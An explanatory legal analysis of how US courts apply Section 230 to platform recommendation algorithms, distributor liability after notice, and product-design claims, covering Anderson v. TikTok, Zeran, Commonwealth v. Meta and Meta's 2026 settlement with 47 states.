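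This has the awkward result that a platform ranking purely by predicted clicks could keep its immunity, while one that demoted self-harm videos under its own rules could lose immunity for its feed. *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* gave platforms much the same incentive not to moderate in 1995, and Congress passed Section 230 largely to remove it. However, few large platforms rank purely by predicted clicks. X, for example, also applies its own rules on which posts may appear.

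Courts may also become less willing to call feeds expression. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila, a federal trial judge in California, refused to block a state law that restricts addictive algorithmic feeds for minors unless a parent consents. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, argued that his order casts doubt on the supposed trade-off between First Amendment and Section 230 protection. If judges decide that such feeds are not expression, platforms will lose a constitutional defence, but plaintiffs will no longer be able to rely on *Anderson*'s premise, taken from *Moody*, that a platform's feed is its own speech.

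### Whether a platform can speak and publish at once

The main objection to *Anderson* concerns step 3. When a newspaper prints a reader's letter, the choice to print it is the newspaper's own expression, but the newspaper is still publishing someone else's words. Section 230 forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher of another person's information, and publishers ordinarily exercise editorial judgement. A platform can therefore be speaking for First Amendment purposes while Section 230 still protects it from liability as the publisher of what its users wrote.

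Goldman made the same point about *Doe 1* in 2026, writing that *Moody* did not mention Section 230 and that users' posts remain users' posts when a platform chooses among them. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit's Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) called the ruling "pure poppycock".

If applied consistently, the reasoning in *Anderson* would also reach far beyond recommendations. According to Shwartz's summary of *Moody*, platforms shape users' posts into their own speech products by removing some, ranking the rest and adding warnings. If these choices made a feed first-party speech under Section 230, a platform that deleted abusive posts would be speaking through the posts it kept. Prodigy would likewise have been speaking through the message board it moderated, so Section 230 would not protect it, even though Congress wrote the law in response to Prodigy's defeat in court.

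Shwartz avoided that conclusion by limiting her holding. She relied on the fact that TikTok's promotion of the video "was not contingent upon any specific user input". She wrote that TikTok might look "more like a repository of third-party content" if Nylah had found the video by searching. Anderson's lawyers also accepted that Section 230 may well cover TikTok's initial decision to carry the video. In the restaurant example, Section 230 would then protect the platform for showing the post on its author's page, and perhaps in search results, but not for pushing it into strangers' feeds.

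That is a sensible limit, but it does not follow from the premise about expression. A search engine that ranks results by its own standards also makes editorial choices, even when the user has typed a query. The limit makes more sense if the objection is to pushing material at people who didn't ask for it, which applies whether or not the pushing counts as speech.

Shwartz also quoted Justice Clarence Thomas, who complained in a 2024 dissent that platforms accept responsibility for their sites when it brings constitutional protection and disclaim it when it could bring liability. This is a fair criticism of a generous law, but the two positions are compatible. A newspaper has First Amendment rights over its letters page and can be liable for what it prints there, whereas Congress let platforms keep the rights and removed most of the liability. One can think this too generous and still accept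 that Congress enacted it.

Some people who welcomed the outcome disliked the court's reasoning. McBrien (2024), writing for the privacy group EPIC in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agreed that Section 230 did not bar the claims about TikTok's design. Judge Paul Matey, who sat on Shwartz's panel, also thought TikTok's targeted recommendations fell outside the immunity, but he called them TikTok's conduct, not its speech. He warned that using "speech" to describe both the statute and the Constitution confuses two legal meanings. His own theory depended on what TikTok knew about the videos.

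### Whether the suit is about the recommendation or the video

Step 5 holds only if Anderson's claims are about TikTok's suggestion and not about the video. The suggestion that Nylah would find the video interesting was harmless in itself and proved accurate, but she died because of what the video showed.

A negligence claim can get around this. A shop assistant who hands fireworks to a ten-year-old is at fault even though someone else made the fireworks, and Anderson likewise claims that TikTok was careless in choosing this video for a child. But a jury would have to consider what the video showed to find that choice careless. A Ninth Circuit judge applying the *Barnes* test would say that TikTok could meet such a duty only by reviewing its users' videos, and that reviewing them is publishing.

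Defamation fits the theory less well. The restaurant owner objects that the accusation is false, but the platform's suggestion that people might want to read it contains no false statement about her. To win, she would have to hold the platform responsible for the accusation itself, which subsection (c)(1) was written to prevent. Shwartz acknowledged that TikTok's own speech "captures certain third-party speech". A court could take this to mean that everything in a curated feed is the platform's own speech, including false accusations, but Section 230 would then protect very little of what people see on a modern platform.

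### Where Berzon and Nelson part

The Rohingya plaintiffs made a similar argument from *Moody*, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it in *Doe 1*. Judge Ryan Nelson's majority opinion conceded that if the algorithm were Meta's own message, "Section 230 might be avoided". But *Dyroff* had already settled that recommending content is a publisher's work, not the platform's own message. The judges explained their objections to that precedent in two concurrences.

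Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would exclude all recommendations from Section 230's protection, whether made by a personalised system, a general engagement formula or a person. She would limit "publisher" to traditional activities, such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter material, a view she first set out in a 2021 concurrence in *Gonzalez v. Google*. She wrote that she struggled to see what Grindr's practice of matching users by location had to do with publishing. She also relied on *Moody* and *Anderson* to reason that recommendations are "distinct messages" from the company that makes them. She would have held that Section 230 did not bar the Rohingya claims.

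Her distinction between publishing a post and promoting it is easy to apply to a friend suggestion or an emailed alert. It is harder to apply to a feed, which shows only a few of the candidate posts. The others are still on their authors' pages, so the platform has not withdrawn them, but hardly anyone will see them. Choosing which posts appear is a decision about both what to show and what to recommend.

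Nelson wanted a narrower change. He thought the circuit's worst errors, *Dyroff* in particular, concerned algorithms that tailor their selections to each user's habits and preferences. Modern systems, he wrote, can be "incomprehensible, sometimes even to their own designers", and much of their matchmaking is not publishing by any fair definition. Even if it is, *Moody* suggests that the platform is publishing its own content.

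He did not think the 2009 algorithm was the right one on which to overturn precedent, because it was primitive, was not tailored to individual users, and did not promote or hide posts because of what they said. He suggested waiting for a case about a personalised system, or one in which a platform had boosted posts because of its own values. He thought TikTok's algorithm was an example of both. Berzon disputed his account of the facts, because the complaint also alleged that Facebook recommended content based on users' previously expressed interests and connected people with similar ones.

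Nelson's two arguments against modern systems are in tension. The less human judgement an algorithm reflects, the less it resembles an editor, but the harder it becomes to call its output the company's message. This tension does not protect the platform, because a plaintiff needs only one of the arguments to succeed. Goldman rejected the first, arguing that colonial printers would have happily automated their work if they could. On the second, Nelson admitted that whether a feed is speech under the First Amendment is "distinct from" whether it is first-party content under Section 230. "We have never squared that circle", he wrote, and noted that the Supreme Court had not either.

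### The split between the appeals courts

As of early December 2026, a parent in Tawainna Anderson's position could get past Section 230 in a federal court in Philadelphia but would probably fail in Los Angeles or New York. Shwartz recognised in 2024 that her ruling might conflict with those of other circuits, and listed decisions from seven of them. Only *Force* and *Dyroff* were directly about algorithmic recommendations. The rest concerned broader editorial choices, such as whether to take a post down. All seven came before *Moody*, so other courts could reconsider.

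The Fourth and Ninth Circuits have since declined to change course, the Fourth in ruling for Meta in February 2025 in the Charleston church shooting case and the Ninth in *Doe 1*. Berzon and Nelson described courts that had narrowed the immunity after *Moody*, but the only appeals court ruling either of them cited as having done so for recommendations was *Anderson*. In *Doe v. Facebook* in November 2026, the Ninth Circuit quoted Berzon to support its view that *Moody* had not overruled *Dyroff*. She had written, as a complaint, that the circuit's cases kept reinforcing a broad reading of "publisher".

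The Supreme Court could settle the matter, but it passed up two chances to do so in 2025. In the Charleston case, the ABA Journal reported, Clementa Pinckney's daughter argued that Facebook had used Dylann Roof's internet history to connect him with communities that made his views more extreme. In the other case, SCOTUSblog's *Doe v. Grindr Inc* reports that the boy's lawyers directly asked the justices whether "algorithmically recommending nearby strangers to one another" is a traditional publishing function, and that the justices refused without comment to hear the case.

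Shwartz's ruling sent *Anderson* back to the trial court in Pennsylvania, leaving the judge there to decide whether Section 230 bars any claims that do not depend on the algorithm. The ruling removed TikTok's immunity for the recommendations but did not decide whether TikTok had been negligent or had caused Nylah's death. Because it described the recommendations as protected expression, TikTok could still raise a First Amendment defence.

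The Ninth Circuit has the clearest opportunity to narrow the split, because the Rohingya plaintiffs have asked it to rehear their case, which Meta opposes. If the court agreed, eleven judges drawn mostly at random would decide the case. *What's the future of the Communications Decency Act in the 9th Circuit?*, an article in the newsletter partoftheappeal, uses the judges' records to count four strong votes and six weak ones for narrowing the immunity. The pool has about thirty judges, so a random draw would on average include three or four of those ten, and a majority requires six. The plaintiffs would probably need support from judges who have not yet taken a clear position.

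The panel that decided *Doe v. Facebook* in November cited *Doe 1* without noting any rehearing, which suggests that the court had not granted one by then. As Goldman pointed out, even if the full court held that Section 230 immunity does not cover recommendations, the plaintiffs could not revive the case without also overturning the trial court's ruling that they sued too late.

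## The case for liability after notice

Suppose the restaurant owner tells the platform that the accusation is false, and the platform keeps showing it. A bookshop that kept selling a libellous book after such a warning could be liable, and several judges think a platform should be too. They read Section 230 as removing only publisher liability, which leaves platforms with the lighter liability of a distributor. Liability would then depend more on what the platform knew than on whether it stored the post or recommended it.

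### Zeran v. America Online

The courts' main answer to this view comes from a case about a prank. On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a message on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board advertising "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" with slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle home number of Kenneth Zeran, who could not change the number because he ran his business on it. Zeran called AOL that day, and an employee promised to remove the message but said that AOL did not post retractions. More advertisements followed, for shirts, bumper stickers and key chains, and Zeran kept calling AOL. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. The next day an Oklahoma City radio announcer read out the first message and urged listeners to call him, and Zeran received death threats.

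Zeran sued AOL for removing the messages too slowly, refusing to post retractions and failing to screen for similar messages. He argued that his calls had put AOL in the position of a bookseller who knows what is in the book. Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected this argument in the Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). In defamation law, anyone who passes on a statement "publishes" it, so a bookshop is also a publisher, though the law treats it more leniently. Wilkinson concluded that distributor liability is "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability", and that Section 230 bars both. He reasoned that a warning pushes a platform further into the publisher's role, because the platform must then decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the message.

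Wilkinson also predicted that, under liability after notice, each complaint would require a quick investigation and a legal judgement. Because a platform could be liable for leaving a message up but not for taking it down, it would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", whether or not they were defamatory. Platforms would also stop looking for abuse, since finding it would give them the knowledge that made them liable. Anyone who disliked a message could threaten the platform just by calling the message libel.

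He had no evidence for these predictions, because AOL won before either side had to produce any. Zeran's complaint also needed little investigation, since AOL had agreed on the first day that the message should come down. But the reasoning about incentives doesn't depend on Zeran's case, and courts across the country adopted it. The Florida Supreme Court's *Doe v. AOL* (2001) applied it to a plaintiff who expressly relied on the bookseller's rule. Platforms' trade associations still defend it, as in CCIA and NetChoice's *Amicus Brief of CCIA NetChoice et al* (2024).

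### Thomas, Matey and Nelson

The best-known reply came from Justice Thomas (2020), in *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC*, a dispute between two makers of filtering software that the Supreme Court declined to hear. He agreed with that decision but attached a statement, which binds no court, urging his colleagues to reconsider Section 230 in a suitable case. He gave three reasons for doubting *Zeran*:

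- The Act that contained Section 230 also made it a crime to "knowingly" display obscene material to children, even if someone else had created it, and allowed civil suits over it. Thomas found it odd that Congress would impose distributor liability in one section and silently abolish it in another.
- *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, the ruling that provoked Section 230, used "publisher" and "distributor" as the names of different things. Congress was legislating a year later and would be expected to use the words in the same way.
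- Congress could have written that no platform "shall be held liable" for other people's information. It used those words in the next subsection, on removing material, but not in this one.

Thomas conceded that some authorities blur the terms "publisher" and "distributor", including a leading textbook that calls distributors "secondary publishers". The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, supports him better. Brookings' *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* quotes a passage in which a distributor is someone who "delivers or transmits defamatory matter published by a third person", which makes the third person the publisher.

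Goldman called the statement "procedurally troubling and substantively wrong" in *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*. Thomas had written it without briefs on the question.

Judge Paul Matey described the history of liability based on knowledge in his partial dissent from Shwartz's ruling in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Telegraph companies were ordinarily not responsible for the messages they carried, but they could be liable if they knew a message was harmful. Similarly, a railway was not liable for a passenger's crime unless it knew the passenger was using the train to commit it. On this account, *Cubby v. CompuServe* applied an old rule to a new kind of carrier, and Congress gave no sign of wanting to abolish that rule when it set out to overturn *Stratton Oakmont*.

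Matey then concluded that Section 230 barred Tawainna Anderson's claim that TikTok had hosted the Blackout Challenge videos, but not her claims that it kept hosting them after learning that children were dying and that it recommended videos it knew to be harmful. Anderson would still have to show that Pennsylvania law made that conduct wrongful. The majority left the question of distributor liability open because it had found that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech.

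In *Doe 1 v. Meta* the Rohingya plaintiffs also argued that Meta was a distributor. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion for the Ninth Circuit dismissed this in a footnote as "a distinction without a difference" under the circuit's precedents. In his concurrence he said that those precedents were wrong and that "publisher" should keep the meaning it had acquired over centuries of speech law. But he also wrote that Section 230 should protect "traditional" activities of "publication and distribution". Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, read that test as leaving simple, untailored algorithms immune. Nelson's two statements are consistent only if immunity for distribution ends once the platform knows what it is distributing, which he did not say explicitly.

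### Barrett v. Rosenthal

The fullest defence of *Zeran* is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006). Stephen Barrett and Timothy Polevoy, both doctors, ran websites exposing health frauds. Ilena Rosenthal, who ran an online discussion group, posted someone else's article to two newsgroups. It accused Polevoy of stalking a Canadian radio producer. The doctors alleged that she kept reposting such messages after Barrett warned her that they were false. An appeals court held that she could be liable as a distributor. The California Supreme Court reversed, though it admitted that broad immunity had "some troubling consequences".

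Its first argument was that Congress had no reason to protect publishers, who bear more responsibility for what they print, and expose distributors, who bear less. That argument doesn't work against Thomas's version of the reading it rejected, which holds every platform to the bookseller's standard, however actively the platform edits. A mere distributor would be no worse off than a publisher.

The court has better evidence about Congress. Representative Chris Cox, the co-author of Section 230, told the House that he wanted to encourage companies "like Prodigy, like CompuServe" to screen material, so he did not think CompuServe should be left exposed to liability. The lower court had cited another line from the same speech, that CompuServe escaped liability because it "was not the publisher or editor", which uses "publisher" in the same sense as Thomas. The speech therefore helps both sides.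 In 2002 Congress extended Section 230's protection to the operators of a new children's web domain, and the House committee, on which Cox sat, wrote in its report that courts had "correctly interpreted" the law, citing *Zeran*. The court acknowledged that judges usually discount a later Congress's view of what an earlier one meant, but the 2002 Congress was passing a law that relied on the interpretation.

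Thomas's points about wording can also be answered. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so a crime of knowingly displaying obscenity can coexist with immunity from state libel suits. And "shall be held liable" would have been a broader shield than Congress needed, even if "publisher" includes distributors, because it might have blocked claims unrelated to publishing, such as those under Santa Monica's rules on holiday bookings. The text alone is inconclusive because "publisher" had both a wide and a narrow sense in 1996.

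The two courts also disagreed about the practical effects of notice liability. The lower court noted that nobody had produced evidence of the burden it would impose, and cited scholars who thought that a platform that deleted posts without checking would lose its reputation. The California Supreme Court replied that this was just as speculative as the predictions in *Zeran*. It added that even a hopeless libel claim is expensive to investigate, because the outcome depends on whether the statement is true, its context, and whether the plaintiff is a public figure. Because a distributor is also liable for what it had reason to know without any complaint, a platform might avoid monitoring its posts and make itself hard to reach. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that *Cubby* rewarded platforms for not knowing what they carried.

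Rosenthal chose someone else's article and put it in front of new readers, doing by hand roughly what a recommender system does. Polevoy argued that Section 230 should protect only passive users. The court answered that selecting material is a traditional part of a publisher's work, and that there is no workable way to distinguish users who choose posts to include from those who choose posts to remove.

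### What a platform would have to know

A bookseller learns what is in a book by reading it or by hearing from someone who has. A recommender system processes every post it ranks and predicts how viewers will react, but nobody at the company learns from those predictions whether the restaurant owner launders money. If courts treated the software's processing as the company's knowledge, the platform would be treated as knowing about everything it carried, and distributor liability would become publisher liability. Knowledge would have to come from a complaint, a moderator who looked at the post, or research showing that a kind of post was causing harm.

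"Reason to know" is harder to define. If a platform predicted that users were likely to report a post, a plaintiff could argue that the prediction should have alerted the company. If courts agreed, platforms would have a reason to stop making these predictions, which help them rank abusive posts lower in the feed. Counting only specific complaints as notice would remove that risk, but it would also let a platform ignore what its own staff had discovered.

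TikTok allegedly knew about Blackout Challenge videos in general, and Matey did not ask whether anyone there had looked at the one Nylah saw. General knowledge is a reasonable standard for a choking game, which is dangerous whoever films it. It does not work for libel, because a platform can know that users post false accusations without knowing whether a particular one is false. Matey gave the example of a telegraph operator who transmits "John is a crook" without knowing that John is honest. The restaurant owner could complain that the accusation is false, but a guilty owner would make the same complaint.

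People also need a way to submit complaints. If platforms were liable only after notice, Facebook's alleged failure to let people in Myanmar report posts in Burmese would have helped Meta avoid liability by keeping it uninformed.

### Copies, and the option of hosting without recommending

Zeran complained about one message and then found others with new slogans and new merchandise. If a complaint covers only the message it names, the victim has to keep searching for as long as the author keeps posting. If it covers every repetition, the platform has to do the searching. Software finds identical copies easily but has more trouble with reworded ones, and a model that looks for similar posts will also find customers defending the owner and news reports about the hoax. A rule could cover exact copies and reposts but require a new complaint for anything reworded.

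Mistakes in matching would do less harm if a platform only had to stop recommending a post after a complaint. The post and its near-copies would stay on their authors' pages but out of strangers' feeds, where X already applies its stricter rules. This would also weaken *Zeran*'s prediction, because a platform worried about liability could protect itself without deleting anything. Complainers could still stop a post from being recommended, and for an unknown author with few followers, that may be little different from having it deleted.

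Under Thomas's and Matey's reading of the statute, a platform that stops recommending unlawful material but knowingly keeps hosting it could still be liable, so removal would remain the safe response to a complaint. Limiting the duty to recommendations would require a different reading or a new statute.

### The restaurant owner before and after her complaint

Under *Zeran*, the restaurant owner's libel claim against the platform fails in all four versions of her case, no matter how often she complains. If distributor liability had survived and she could prove the accusation false, the outcomes would be as follows.

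| How the accusation reached readers | Before she complains | After she complains, if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) On the author's page | Not liable, like a bookshop that has not read the book | Possibly liable for continuing to host it |
| (b) Found by search | Not liable, because ranking a result does not reveal that it is false | Possibly liable, though it could drop the post from results |
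| (c) Pushed into strangers' feeds | Not liable, because predicted replies do not show falsity | Possibly liable, with greater damages because more people see it |
| (d) Boosted for payment | Probably not liable, unless staff who reviewed the advertisement had reason to doubt it | Possibly liable, and least able to plead the burden, since it can pause one paid campaign |

Liability after notice depends more on the complaint than on how the platform delivered the post, and this is the approach's main weakness for anyone who objects to recommending. In (c), the platform may do most of the damage before the owner hears of the post. If 18,000 of 20,000 strangers have seen it by the time she complains, she can recover only for the harm done by the last 2,000 views. The approach therefore works better for slow, lasting injuries than for those caused by a post that spreads in an afternoon.

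### Copyright's notice procedure

American law already has a detailed notice system, in section 512 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998. Because Section 230 does not cover intellectual property, platforms run this system for copyright while remaining immune for libel. For material that users store on a platform, it works in five steps:

1. The platform names an agent to receive complaints.
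2. The copyright owner sends a written notice identifying the work and the copy, and declares under penalty of perjury that the sender may act for the owner.
3. The platform promptly removes the copy and tells the user who posted it.
4. The user may send a counter-notice, swearing that the removal was a mistake, giving a name and address, and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court.
5. The platform restores the copy after ten to fourteen business days, unless the complainant has gone to court.

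A platform that follows the procedure owes no damages to the copyright owner for hosting the copy or to the user for removing it. It must also act if it learns of an infringement another way, but it does not have to monitor its service. European Union law also makes a host's protection depend on what the host knows, and this rule covers all kinds of illegal material.

Both courts in *Barrett* drew on section 512. The lower court thought that Congress's silence about notice in Section 230 left the common law rule in place. The California Supreme Court drew the better inference, that Congress knew how to write a notice rule and had not added one to Section 230 in the eight years since it enacted section 512. This argument concerns what the law is, and is not a reason against adopting a notice procedure.

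The counter-notice addresses the imbalance that worried Wilkinson, because it gives the platform a safe way to put a post back. It would work less well for libel. A platform can compare a copied film with the original, but it has nothing to check a claim about money laundering against, so it would have to act on the owner's word until the author replied. An author who wanted the post restored would have to give a name and address. The owner would then know whom to sue, so a truthful employee who had posted anonymously would have to choose between being identified and leaving the accusation down.

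## The case for suing over product design instead of content

A mother whose thirteen-year-old scrolls until three in the morning cannot blame any single video, and every video may have been lawful, so a rule that made platforms liable for content after notice would not help her. Her lawyers would bring a design claim, arguing that a feature of the product, such as an endless feed, caused the harm, whatever the posts contain. In 2026, Meta faced jury trials over design claims and entered a settlement worth billions of dollars.

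### Lemmon v. Snap

The leading case arose from a crash in Wisconsin in May 2017 that killed three young men. Their car had reached 123 miles an hour before it ran off the road and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat, an app for sending photos and videos that soon disappear, to use a filter that displayed his speed on the picture. The parents of two of the men sued Snap, the app's maker, for negligent design. They said that many users believed Snap would reward them for recording a speed of 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this belief encouraged young people to speed.

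In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit applied its *Barnes* test and found that the claim did not treat Snap as a publisher. The parents accused Snap of breaching every manufacturer's duty not to make a dangerous product. Snap could have met that duty by changing the filter, without monitoring, editing or deleting anything its users sent. The claim also did not rest on anyone else's information, because Snap had built the filter and the reward system itself. The judges added that Section 230 would have stopped the parents from blaming Snap for showing the young men their friends' videos of fast driving.

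The speed filter was an easy case because it was dangerous even if nobody looked at the picture. Infinite scroll is harder to classify. A platform could make its feed stop after fifty posts without reading any of them, which suggests that parents can sue over a child's lost sleep. But publishers also make decisions like how many posts to show. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits over social media addiction, allowed claims about weak parental controls and blocked claims about endless feeds. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the platforms had appealed too early, so it did not review her approach.

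### Commonwealth v. Meta

The highest court in Massachusetts went further than *Lemmon* on 10 April 2026. The state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, had sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it designed Instagram to make children use it compulsively. Mass Law Blog's *Commonwealth v. Meta* (2026) divides the features she blamed into four groups:

- constant notifications, by sound, sight and vibration;
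- infinite scroll and autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap;
- posts that vanish after a short time, so that users fear missing them;
- "intermittent variable rewards", a pattern of unpredictable rewards that the state compared with a slot machine's.

Campbell also accused Meta of deception, alleging that it called its platforms safe and not addictive when its own research showed that Instagram harmed teenagers, and that it claimed to exclude children under 13 while knowing that hundreds of thousands were using the app. Meta asked the court to dismiss all of these claims under Section 230.

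Meta argued that the law covers any claim about whether, how, when, for how long and to whom a platform publishes its users' posts. Justice Dalila Wendlandt, writing for a unanimous court, conceded that this reading had "commonsense appeal" but preferred the older meaning of publisher liability. A libel plaintiff must show that the defendant passed a statement on to someone and must base the claim on the statement's content. Wendlandt called these the dissemination and content elements, and held that a claim treats a platform as a publisher only if it has both.

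The claim about Instagram's features met the first element but not the second. Campbell blamed infinite scroll for prolonging children's time on the app and did not blame anything they saw there. Wendlandt wrote that "the published information itself is not the source of the harm alleged". The deception claims survived because Meta had made the statements itself.

The four groups did not include personalised ranking, though unpredictable rewards come close to it because they depend partly on when Instagram delivers new posts. But Wendlandt wrote that a claim does not fall under Section 230 merely because it concerns publishing, "including the use of algorithms in connection with publishing activities". Under her reasoning, a parent could sue over a ranking system that kept a child scrolling, but not obviously over the system's choice of a dangerous video, since the harm would then come from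 what the video showed.

The Ninth Circuit took a different route in *Lemmon*. Campbell's lawyers cited that case, but Wendlandt rejected the comparison because the speed filter had nothing to do with publishing, whereas infinite scroll and autoplay control how Meta publishes posts. She accepted that Meta was publishing and still denied it protection. EPIC welcomed the result in *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026), but it had urged the court to adopt the Ninth Circuit's test, which it considers more discerning.

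The two approaches lead to different results on several kinds of claim. The table applies them to five. Answers marked "probably" are inferences from the courts' reasoning.

| What the plaintiff blames | Could the suit proceed in the Ninth Circuit? | Could it proceed in Massachusetts? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that encourages speeding | Yes, under *Lemmon* | Yes |
| A feed that never ends | Undecided on appeal | Yes |
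| Ranking that keeps a child scrolling for hours | Probably not, because *Dyroff* treats matching people with posts as publishing | Probably |
| Poor age checks | Not in *Doe v. Facebook* (November 2026), an unpublished ruling | Yes |
| Ranking that shows a child a choking video | Probably not | Probably not, unless the recommendation counts as the platform's own speech |

Because of *Anderson v. TikTok*, a parent whose child died after copying a video is better off suing in Philadelphia, while one whose child cannot stop scrolling has a clearer path in Boston. Design claims don't help the restaurant owner in either city, because she objects to the content of a post about her.

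### An endless scroll of dull posts

Meta argued to the Massachusetts court that its features could not addict anyone without users' posts. On this view, the posts are a necessary link between the feature and the harm, so a lawsuit over the feature is in effect a lawsuit over the posts. After the ruling, a company spokesperson told Lisinski (2026), in *Mass. high court says Meta not shielded from lawsuits over addictive features*, that Meta still rejected "the false distinction between content and platform design".

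Wendlandt replied that it does not matter whether a feature needs some content to work, because Section 230 concerns the basis of liability and Campbell's claim was "indifferent as to the content published". One way to check this is to suppose Instagram had shown a girl football clips instead of make-up tutorials, and she found them just as gripping. If she would have stayed up just as late, her lost sleep does not depend on what any post said. But if she developed an eating disorder after watching hundreds of videos about extreme diets, different videos might have spared her, so a claim about the scroll is partly a claim about the videos.

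The example of dull posts shows only that the content has to be interesting, which isn't enough to support Meta's argument. Players would also get bored with a slot machine that never paid out, but regulators can still limit how fast slot machines spin. However, a casino supplies its own jackpots, while Instagram's posts come from its users, and Congress gave platforms special protection for user content. The dispute is whether that protection covers only the message or also the way a platform delivers it.

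Goldman thinks Section 230 must cover both how a platform selects posts and how it presents them. In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), he extends his view of curation to presentation, which he considers as much a part of publishing as the size of a newspaper's headlines. If courts separate presentation from selection, he predicts, every plaintiff will claim to be suing over the design choices that promoted a post rather than the post itself. "These are literally the same thing in my mind", he writes.

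His prediction about that example is too pessimistic. A plaintiff who blames a platform for promoting a particular post over others is still complaining about what the post said, so the claim satisfies Wendlandt's content element and should fail.

His argument is stronger for cases that mix the two. Nevada alleged that addictive features made young users "spend more time" on Meta's apps and also increased their exposure to "triggering content", including posts that harmed their body image. Lawyers can tell a judge that such a case is about lost time and then show a jury the posts. Judges would have to prevent this by limiting the evidence or the damages, but it is hard to see how a jury could decide how much of a teenager's depression came from the hours she spent on an app and how much from what she saw there.

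Goldman also complains, correctly, that Wendlandt analysed the word "publisher" at length and ignored "speaker", which appears two words later in the statute. But "speaker" would not have helped Meta much. Treating Meta as the speaker of a post means holding it responsible for what the post says, which Campbell was not trying to do.

Personalised ranking is the hardest feature to fit into Wendlandt's scheme. Autoplay works the same way on any sequence of videos, but a ranking system keeps users interested by choosing which ones to show. A court can ignore the content of posts when it considers how long the ranking kept someone on the app, but not when it considers which posts the ranking picked, and most complaints about recommendations are about the posts picked. Design claims can therefore make platforms liable for using engagement ranking to hold attention, but hardly ever for recommending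 a harmful item. Other courts have rejected the design label where the harm came from particular posts, as the Ninth Circuit did in the Rohingya case and a New York appeals court did in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025).

### The verdicts of March 2026

By the time Wendlandt ruled, two juries had already found against Meta in cases that judges had allowed to go to trial despite Section 230. The first verdict came on 24 March 2026 in New Mexico, where Attorney General Raúl Torrez had accused the company of creating a "breeding ground" for adults who prey on children and of hiding what it knew about addiction and other harms. The jury found that Meta had misled users and that its weak safety measures had contributed to the sexual exploitation of minors. It ordered the company to pay $375 million.

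According to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*, that sum reflects the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal. The case was mainly about consumer protection, and the state could use the company's own statements to get around Section 230 without separating design from content. But Goldman notes that some courts have applied Section 230 to claims about a platform's safety promises when the real complaint is about how it moderates posts.

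A day later, a Los Angeles jury reached a verdict on the design theory itself. A young woman had sued Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, saying she became hooked on Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury found both companies liable for her depression and suicidal thoughts and ordered them to pay $6 million. The award is much smaller than New Mexico's, but it was for one person, and thousands of others have similar suits. Hers was a test case, which lawyers try first to learn how juries respond to the evidence. The verdict does not bind any other court, and the finding that the apps caused her illness applies only to her.

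The companies have avoided trial in most of the later test cases. In May 2026 Meta joined Google, TikTok and Snap in settling the first federal case brought by a school district, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies. In July a Florida teenager dropped his suit against Meta before trial (Katz, *Meta Avoids Trial as Teen Drops Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, 2026), and in August a teenage girl did the same with hers against Meta, Google and Snap (Claims Journal, *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the teenagers dropped their suits because their evidence was weak, so the Los Angeles verdict may not be typical.

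### The settlement with 47 states

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in federal court in 2023, and their trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profit ahead of safety and judged its products by how often and how long people used them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun defending its record when the two sides announced a settlement on 26 August, as Ortutay and Chan (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The settlement covered 47 states, including some that had sued in their own courts. A federal judge approved the main settlement, according to China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026).

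The $17 billion in the headlines is a maximum, payable over ten years. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion and the certain part at about $12.7 billion. Meta will pay the rest if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and pay matching amounts. New Jersey's attorney general gave a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). On Meta's figures, the certain part averages $1.27 billion a year, about 0.6 per cent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

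Meta also promised to change how Facebook and Instagram work for users under 18, according to Meta and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| What the change affects | What Meta promised |
|---|---|
| Time | A limit of two hours a day across both apps, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either one |
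| Time | A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use |
| Notifications | No push notifications during school hours or overnight, with exceptions such as direct messages |
| Presentation of posts | Hidden counts of likes, and a switch that turns off autoplay |
| Recommendation | The option of a feed that Meta does not personalise, which a parent can make compulsory |
| Choice of posts | Meta will keep its existing restrictions on content unsuitable for teenagers |

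The limits on time and notifications apply automatically, but the feed stays personalised unless a teenager or parent changes the setting. Few people change default settings, and the teenagers who find the personalised feed hardest to leave have the least reason to switch it off. Neither Meta nor Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, announced any change to infinite scroll or to how Meta weights likes and replies when it ranks posts. California's law on addictive feeds goes further by requiring a parent's consent before platforms show them to minors.

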